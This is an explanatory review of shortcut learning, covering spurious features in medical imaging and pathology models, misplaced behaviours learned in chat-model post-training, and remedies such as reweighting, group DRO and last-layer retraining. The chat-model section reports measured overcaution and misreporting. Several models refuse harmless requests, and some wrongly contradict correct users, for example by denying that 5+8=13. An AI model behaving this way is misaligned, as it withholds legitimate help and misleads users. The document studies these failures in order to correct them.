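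#### When a shortcut works everywhere

Testing a classifier at a new hospital does not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and that this difference was similar in both of their datasets, so some of the remaining performance may also have been spurious.

Zech and colleagues describe how a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, can instead learn to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The network might do well on archived images from any hospital but miss the condition in patients who arrive in an emergency department and have not yet been treated.

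Tests that cover up parts of an image have a similar limit. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered the relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that its networks could use the irrelevant parts. The same comparison found no sign of a shortcut in eye images for glaucoma, but it could miss a network that relied on the wrong feature within the relevant region.

Careful curation removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could serve as shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not test for.

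### Current medical models

Many newer medical models learn general features from large image collections, and other developers then train small classifiers on those features. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a pneumothorax classifier on features from MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. The classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with chest drains and 0.812 on images without. Earlier researchers had reported 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network trained on the same NIH collection.

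The comparison is weak evidence for this apparent large improvement because Pedersen and colleagues divided the healthy patients by drain as well as the ill ones. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help to rank them, so a classifier could rely heavily on drains and still have similar AUCs in both groups. A more direct test would compare ill patients without drains to healthy patients with them. The drain labels for healthy patients also came from another network, which missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

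#### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

There is more evidence about current models in pathology, where *foundation models* turn small patches of a tissue slide into embeddings. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so each image carries a signature of its hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models with 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then divided the number of these neighbours that shared the patch's cancer type by the number that shared its medical centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest score they mention is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre with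 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

The signature also affected diagnoses. The researchers took two cancer types with slides from all five centres and looked at patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong type. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

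Foundation models of this kind generally learn from images without diagnoses, so they can learn the signature even if hospital and disease are not paired in their data. The signature is an available feature in Hermann and colleagues' sense, and a later classifier can use it as a shortcut if its own training data are uneven. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* reports a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

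*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PathoROB, a larger public benchmark. Its robustness index, from 0 to 1, is the share of neighbours that match a patch in class, among those that match it in either class or centre but not both. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, gives scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Standardising the stains and correcting the embeddings, even together, did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

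Developers can now reduce the signature considerably. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to match images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners. The model has to find the matching patch among 900 candidates that all share one stain and scanner, so it can't use the signature to pick the right one. Across seven models, the method raised the robustness index from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91.

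Some of that rise may be due to selection, because the researchers used the same index to decide which stage of training to keep. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on the benchmark changed by at most half a percentage point. The fine-tuned models did better on average across a separate set of 38 classification tasks, but it is unclear how many errors the method would prevent at new hospitals.

### A search for misplaced behaviour in chat models

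Unlike a diagnosis, most behaviours of a chat model are right in some situations and wrong in others. Developers teach these behaviours in *post-training*, which uses many datasets to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. One dataset might teach the model to write code and another to refuse dangerous requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that a model can learn to apply a behaviour whenever a prompt resembles the dataset, or "chunk", that taught it. The dataset's examples demonstrate the behaviour but rarely show where it would be wrong.

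When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 could treat the message as a riddle.

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such errors. It needs no access to a model's weights or training data. The user describes a failure in words, such as contradicting someone who is right, and the search proceeds in rounds:

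1. SURF draws up to five attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", from a list based on the prompts in a public training dataset.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of these attributes. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far. In the next round, it draws each attribute in proportion to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.

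If one attribute occurs in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70, and another occurs only in a fourth with a score of 80, SURF draws the first three times as often as the second. Scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Because separate runs converge on different attributes, the researchers typically ran SURF 15 times in parallel for each model and type of failure.

They searched for five types of failure in models of late 2025 and in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The figures are the percentages of the search's final prompts that produced the failure:

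| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
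| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

#### What the percentages measure

Each percentage is based on the 75 best prompts from the whole search, which covers between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts (360 per round, 5 to 15 rounds, 15 runs). The 100% for GPT-5.1 therefore means that all 75 prompts led to unwarranted refusals. This could happen even if the model had refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts in the search, and the figure does not estimate how often users encounter such refusals.

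A low score could also mean either that models rarely make the error or that SURF is poor at finding it, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge for mathematics. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made its failures easier to find than those of other models. The contrast between Haiku and Opus on refusals is too large to dismiss, since both went through the same procedure, but smaller differences may be due to chance in where the runs settled.

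The failures were repeatable. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent and only slightly lower after rewording.

Some failures depended on exact wording. Haiku denied that the sum was correct in all 20 trials of "Does 2+5=7?" and all 20 of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but in none of the 20 trials each of "2+5=7?" and "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in these differences, and the cause is unknown because Anthropic's training data are not public.

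The searches used no *system prompt*, the set of standing instructions that companies usually add to their own chat products. With Anthropic's published system prompts, the Claude models still failed, but much less often, and the failures were harder to reproduce.

### Tracing a failure to training examples

Tülu 3 is useful for studying what causes failures because Ai2 released all of its training data. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, searches that data for the prompt feature that triggered a failure. A language model first lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response for every training example. TURF then groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.

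One judge model describes the response in a failed exchange without being told what was wrong with it, so that it doesn't merely restate the complaint. A second judge picks the response attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs with them. Its suspected trigger is the attribute of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

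In one example, the model was asked to explain the sorting method mergesort in ten words or fewer, without code, but it gave a long answer with code. The attribute "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000, and "mentions Python" had 312.

The counts are not adjusted for how common an attribute is. If 80% of all training prompts were polite, politeness would get about 800 hits for any behaviour. Gardner and colleagues' significance test avoids this by subtracting the count expected by chance. TURF's result is best used to suggest what to test next.

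### Patterns in Tülu 3's data

SURF found that Tülu 3 often wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal words. TURF gave "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also learned to associate LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX appears in 23% of the prompts in the numinamath dataset, but in only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. In numinamath, 65% of the responses use SymPy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it sometimes invents the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented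 results were often wrong.

A third pattern suppresses reasoning. Tülu 3's training data include tasks that use headings such as "Context:" and ask the model to extract a one-word answer from a text. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style, but without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The new style had little effect on the response length or accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, so it had not simply made the questions harder.

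A model can learn a shortcut from just a few examples. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples identify Ai2 as its maker, yet the model sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 too. It also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, apparently because several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of that phone.

#### Inventions that the model denies

The CoCoNot dataset has roughly 11,000 prompts that train a model to push back when a user is wrong. In about 250 of them, the user credits someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says that the person did not invent it. After training on this dataset, Tülu 3 also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

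In these 250 examples, the form of the question and a false premise always occur together, and the form is easier to recognise than the historical fact.

### Retraining without the examples

The strength of the evidence for these cases varies. For formal words, it consists of a correlation in the data and matching behaviour in the model. For LaTeX and the extraction format, the researchers changed the prompt and measured the effect. This shows that the model responds to the feature, but not where it learned to do so. To find that out, they would have to change the training data and retrain the model, as they did for two other patterns.

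The simpler of these patterns is that Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples pair such a problem with the phrase, and 93% of the responses to such problems include it. Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these examples, leaving the phrase in some and deleting it from others. The models used the phrase less when more examples lacked it, and never when it was absent from the data, so pretraining was not the source.

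They then varied the number of false inventions in the training data and, separately, the number of true ones with correct answers. The models denied true inventions less often when false ones were removed or true ones were added. Adding true inventions helps because it breaks the link in the training data between inventions and denial. In every condition, the models still rejected more than 90% of false attributions, so the error could be corrected without losing the intended behaviour.

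When the researchers left out the rest of CoCoNot, the models denied true inventions less often overall, so general training in disagreement had contributed to the error. Auditing only the 250 examples would not have revealed this.

#### What later training and context do

After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Murray and colleagues compared the model after each stage. Some learned patterns became stronger and others weaker, and no rule would have predicted which, but they generally did not disappear. The effect of LaTeX persisted even after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which should have discouraged wrong answers based on invented output. Larger versions of Tülu 3, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, had also learned the patterns tested.

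The retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement learning stages. They show that the fine-tuning data cause the errors, but not how much of the improvement would remain in a finished model.

The model denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were examples of rebuttals, possibly because the training examples contained no earlier exchanges. Tests that ask a single question may therefore overstate how often the error occurs in longer conversations.

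### A later case from reinforcement learning

Tülu 3's recipe dates from 2024. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), reinforcement learning became the main part of post-training in 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Supervised examples may therefore explain less of a newer model's behaviour than of Tülu 3's.

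OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for this playful style gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with them. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread further when developers reused the model's answers as training examples, and it found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

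OpenAI could count how often the word appeared in real use, which SURF's searches cannot do. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less well supported than the result on inventions, because it does not report training the same model with and without the reward. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

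## Trials of remedies, and where the shortcut sits in the network

Researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training data, the loss, or the last layer of a network that has already learned one. Many of these remedies require *group labels*, which record each example's spurious feature as well as its class.

| Remedy | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing groups | Copies or discards examples until all groups have the same size | Group labels for the training data |
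| Filtering | Discards examples that a model solves too easily | A model to do the filtering |
| Counterfactual data | Adds edited copies of examples that differ only in the core feature | A way to edit that feature alone |
| Reweighting | Multiplies the loss on each example by a fixed weight for its group | Group labels for the training data |
| Group DRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | Group labels for the training data |
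| Last-layer retraining | Replaces the final layer of a trained network | Group labels for a small held-out set |

Adding question-answer data to plain statements of fact is also a change to the data, but it needs no group labels.

### Reweighting and group DRO

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is the most common test of these remedies. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes a version whose 4,795 training images form four groups of very unequal size. The usual weight for a group is the total number of images divided by the number in the group.

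| Group | Images | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,486 | 1.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,069 | 4.5 |

These weights give every group the same total influence, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images, so without reweighting, the weight on the background in the two-weight linear classifier would start to grow 90% as fast as the weight on the core feature. After reweighting, the background matches the bird in exactly half of the weighted total, so the weight on the background does not grow at first.

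Balancing has the same aim. One way is to keep the 56 images of waterbirds on land and draw 56 from each of the other groups, leaving 224 images, less than 5% of the data. This crude method has a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% in a comparison in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The 224 images are probably enough because networks for this task usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Equal groups are a convention, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) examines how performance depends on the proportions.

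Fixed weights ignore the fact that some groups are harder to fit than others. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Sagawa and colleagues wrote the standard training algorithm for group DRO. It gives each group $g$ a share $q_g$ of the influence over training. At each step it draws an example with loss $\ell$ and multiplies the share of that example's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to one and updates the network's weights in proportion to the group's share. A group with a high loss gains influence until its loss falls.

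If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. This need not be true of neural networks. In a counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

### Results on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO, searching over the same penalties and stopping times for each. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, both from 2026, provide more recent figures. The second paper includes Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples that a first network got wrong.

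| Source | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| | Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | Ordinary | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| | Group DRO | 94.8% | 82.2% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 94.3% | 90.7% |
| *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* | Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% |
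| | Just Train Twice | 89.3% | 83.8% |

Only rows from the same source can be compared directly. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training differs by 11 points between the first two sources, and *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports a third value, 69.1%. Group DRO's scores vary by nine points. A lead of two or three points over a figure copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a new remedy is better.

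Within each source's results, the remedies clearly help on Waterbirds, but reweighting does not help on every dataset. On MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Reweighting appears to have favored the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group-based remedies also rely on each group looking the same in use as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this by changing the mix of species within the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell for most of the methods it compared, and for PDE, one of the best on the original test, it fell by about 35%.

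### Why the weights can stop mattering

Reweighting can lose its effect if training continues until the network fits every example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that the weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave the same results as no weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with consistent results.

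The exponential loss from the linear theory shows why. For an example with weight $w$ and margin $m$ (the label times the score),

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of $w$ thus has the same effect on the loss as lowering the margin by $\ln w$. A waterbird on land is weighted 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1, so the two affect training equally when the waterbird's margin is 4.1 higher. This difference matters a lot when margins are around 5. But a network that already fits every example can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and once margins are around 100, a difference of 4.1 barely affects where the decision boundary lies. In linear models, training approaches the same max-margin classifier whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal analysis that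 also covers deep networks.

Group DRO has the same weakness, because a network with almost no training loss in any group has already met its objective. Sagawa and colleagues found that preventing a perfect fit restored the benefit. They did this with a penalty on squared weights 10,000 times the usual strength, or by stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Settings | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
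|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, trained to convergence | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

The penalty does not help by itself, because a network that can't fit everything will, under ordinary training, make its errors in the smallest group, where they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1% at the usual settings, the same as for ordinary training, and rose to 86.7% with a strong penalty. Byrd and Lipton also found that a penalty on squared weights restored some of the effect of reweighting, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

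Even with a strong penalty, small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

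The loss that Behnia and colleagues analysed keeps its effect even when the model fits every example:

$$\omega_g\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta_g m+\iota_g}\right).$$

The weight $\omega_g$ and the constant $\iota_g$ matter less as $m$ grows, but the factor $\Delta_g$ continues to matter. In the high-dimensional linear setting, the final margins are proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. If $\Delta_g$ is 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority, minority examples end up with margins 19 times as large.

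### What retraining the last layer can repair

All these methods retrain the whole network, which may be unnecessary if the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so the networks could use only the bird to classify each image.

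| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background could recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Much of this ability probably came from pretraining on ImageNet. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without pretraining. Like Shah and colleagues, they used images with a simple digit above a more complex picture. Even when a network got every mismatched image wrong, a linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from the network's features. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower pictures were cars and trucks, which are hard to tell apart.

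A remedy called *deep feature reweighting* trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on held-out data with groups of equal size. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights on unhelpful features toward zero, and its final weights are the average of ten fits to different balanced samples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

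Last-layer retraining can only use features the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet network that tends to classify objects by texture. When an image had the shape of one class and the texture of another, the network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

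Retraining the last layer also needs examples that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* repeated its Waterbirds comparison without the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% for ordinary training, 27.6% for group DRO and 15.1% for last-layer retraining. Core features may well have survived in these networks, as they did in the experiment with grey backgrounds, but the data used to retrain the last layer did not favor them over the background.

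### How the shortcut spreads through the layers

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights on the features, not the features themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcut learning involves the whole network. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, one with a spurious correlation (skewed data) and one without (clean data), as well as hybrids in which some layers learned from clean data and others from skewed data.

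For a network with features $f$ and a last layer $c$, let $E(c,f)$ be the error rate on clean test images. Two differences measure what the skewed features do:

$$\text{encoding}=E(c_{skew},f_{skew})-E(c_{skew},f_{clean}),$$

$$\text{forgetting}=E(c_{clean},f_{skew})-E(c_{clean},f_{clean}).$$

*Encoding* is how much the skewed features encourage a last layer trained on skewed data to use the shortcut. *Forgetting* is how much harm they do even when the last layer learns from clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and moved the boundary between clean and skewed training one block at a time. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where the background matched the bird in nearly all skewed training images, the blocks accounted for these shares of the added error:

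| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features, while deep layers mostly forget core ones. Encoding does come earlier in the network than forgetting, but not always in shallow layers. On CelebA, where the shortcut is a person's gender, about 60% of the encoding occurred in the fifth of the six blocks. The transformer they tested encoded a simple watermark mainly in its second and third blocks.

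The results agree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The 67.0% in the table means that training only the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds of the added errors. The skewed network had an error rate of 18.2% and the clean one 2.1%, so this repair would lower the skewed network's rate to about 7.4%. Across the four architectures, the last layer's share of forgetting on Waterbirds was between 67% and 80%. Much of what the paper calls forgetting therefore occurs because the last layer fails to use features that the network still has.

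A good last layer can repair most of the damage, but the remaining 20–33% comes from the features, mostly those in the block just before the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues were therefore too quick to say that the features are not the problem, although the two experiments used different networks and different correlations. The encoding results also suggest that clean training of the features can prevent most of the damage, because a last layer trained on skewed data then made almost no additional errors.

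No single block accounts for the shortcut. In the watermark experiment, training one block on skewed data and the rest on clean data caused at most 10% of the damage. Where the network encodes the shortcut depends mainly on the dataset and the architecture, so a rule such as "retrain the third block" is unlikely to work in general.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks only partly separate spurious features from other features, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. Deleting the neurons that respond to a spurious feature may therefore also remove useful information.

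The presence of a spurious feature inside a network does not mean that it drives the answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted one of two cues in film reviews, either capital letters for negative reviews or a speaker number that matched the sentiment. With a cue in 99% of the training reviews, Gemma 3 1B was 60.2% accurate on unaltered reviews after training with capitals and 84.2% after training with speaker numbers. A linear classifier could read the speaker number from the model's internal states almost perfectly, but the direction that encoded it was nearly perpendicular to the one that encoded sentiment.

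Singh also tried a penalty that pushes the two directions apart. It raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four trials with capital letters or word overlap. Identical gains are surprising, and the trials need repeating before anyone relies on the result.

### The case against balancing

The remedies with group labels each target a correlation that someone has named. Language data contain many more, and Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot remove them all and should not try. They begin with four training reviews:

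| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word is a shortcut. But a model can still memorise word pairs, and may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would still leave longer combinations that it could memorise. A dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text would contain nothing to learn from.

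Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. To build the commonsense test HellaSwag, researchers filtered out the examples that an existing model found easy. The first models tested on it scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. Scores on WinoGrande, another filtered dataset, rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take these gains as a sign that larger models find subtler correlations. The scores alone do not establish this, because the larger models may also have become better at the task.

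They also object that balancing can remove useful knowledge. Without further context, a question about the president of the United States is usually about the current one. A model trained on data in which every name was equally likely could not assume this. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather teach models to recognise when context is missing and to ask or abstain.

They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation. Their argument is therefore against complete balance, which no remedy in the Waterbirds trials attempts. Their example shows that a model can still learn the meaning of "not" from a dataset balanced for single words.

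### Surface features that the task needs

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name in a film review, because replacing the name does not change whether the review is favourable. Others are necessary for determining the label but not enough by themselves, such as the word "not", whose removal from a sentence often changes the correct label.

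They define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were different, and the *probability of sufficiency* as the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name is low on both. Negation and word overlap between two sentences are high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

Balancing suits irrelevant features because it restores the independence that the feature and the label would have without biased data collection. For necessary features, such as the word "not", balancing can still help a model learn how the word combines with others, but equal performance with and without the word is the wrong goal. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing such a feature from a model's internal states hurt performance considerably. The worry about losing useful knowledge therefore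 applies more to erasing features than to adding examples that show how they work.

The distinction also makes success harder to measure. A test that keeps word overlap high while changing the label has to change something else, such as the grammar. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs with high overlap and no entailment, but on 93.6% of similar pairs from MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the failure that researchers usually attribute to the shortcut.

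### Trials of generated counterfactuals

The two examples in a *counterfactual pair* share the surface feature but differ in what determines the label. For example, VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, pairs each question with two pictures that give different answers. People used to write most such examples, which was expensive, but language models can now produce them in large numbers.

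Román Jaimes used this method on SNLI, the set of sentence pairs in which "nobody is" always signals a contradiction. The procedure selects hypotheses that contain such phrases and has a language model edit the premise slightly so that the label changes. If the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", the edited premise might put their trampoline indoors. Each edit must pass two further checks, also made by language models. This produced 14,631 edited training examples. A classifier passes the *consistency* test on an example only if it labels both the original and the edited version correctly.

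| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on the pairs alone | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on the pairs and fresh samples of original data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Román Jaimes attributes the fall in accuracy to 84.1% to forgetting. Part of the fall may have a more desirable cause, which is that the model relies less on telltale phrases that the pairs make useless but that still help on SNLI's test set. Whatever the cause, mixing in the original data recovered most of the accuracy without reducing consistency. This counts against the idea that breaking a correlation must make a model lose much of its other knowledge.

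The gain in consistency is probably somewhat inflated, because the same procedure produced the training and test pairs. None of the edited examples has the label "neutral", so traces of the language model's editing could become a shortcut for ruling that label out. Testing on pairs written by people would settle this.

Trials in 2026 applied the same principle elsewhere. Murray and colleagues corrected Tülu 3's denials of true inventions by adding true inventions to its training data. Moya and colleagues used generated ties to reduce reliance on irrelevant hotel details. For images, swapping backgrounds can create the combinations of bird and background that a dataset lacks, which neither reweighting nor last-layer retraining can do.

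### When nobody knows the shortcut

Someone must identify the spurious feature before group labels or targeted edits can be used. Just Train Twice is meant to avoid this step by treating the examples that a first network misclassifies as likely minority examples.

This works only if the first network makes enough errors. In Singh's experiment with capital letters, 99% of the 10,000 training reviews contained the cue, so about 100 did not. The first Llama model got only seven training examples wrong. Weighting these examples five times as heavily had little effect, and accuracy on unaltered reviews was 67.9%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar limit on Waterbirds, where the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.4% to 61.3% when the training data contained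 no mismatched backgrounds.

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose among trained networks. *ProME* (2026), for example, infers groups from the training data but uses labelled validation groups to select the final model. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that anyone who has such labels would do better to train on them as well.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists a few methods that use no group labels at any stage. Such methods can score well. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) gives one of them, DISC, a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, close to the 89.9% for group DRO. But researchers who work with Waterbirds know that its shortcut is the background, and this knowledge can influence a method's design even if the training code never receives a group label.

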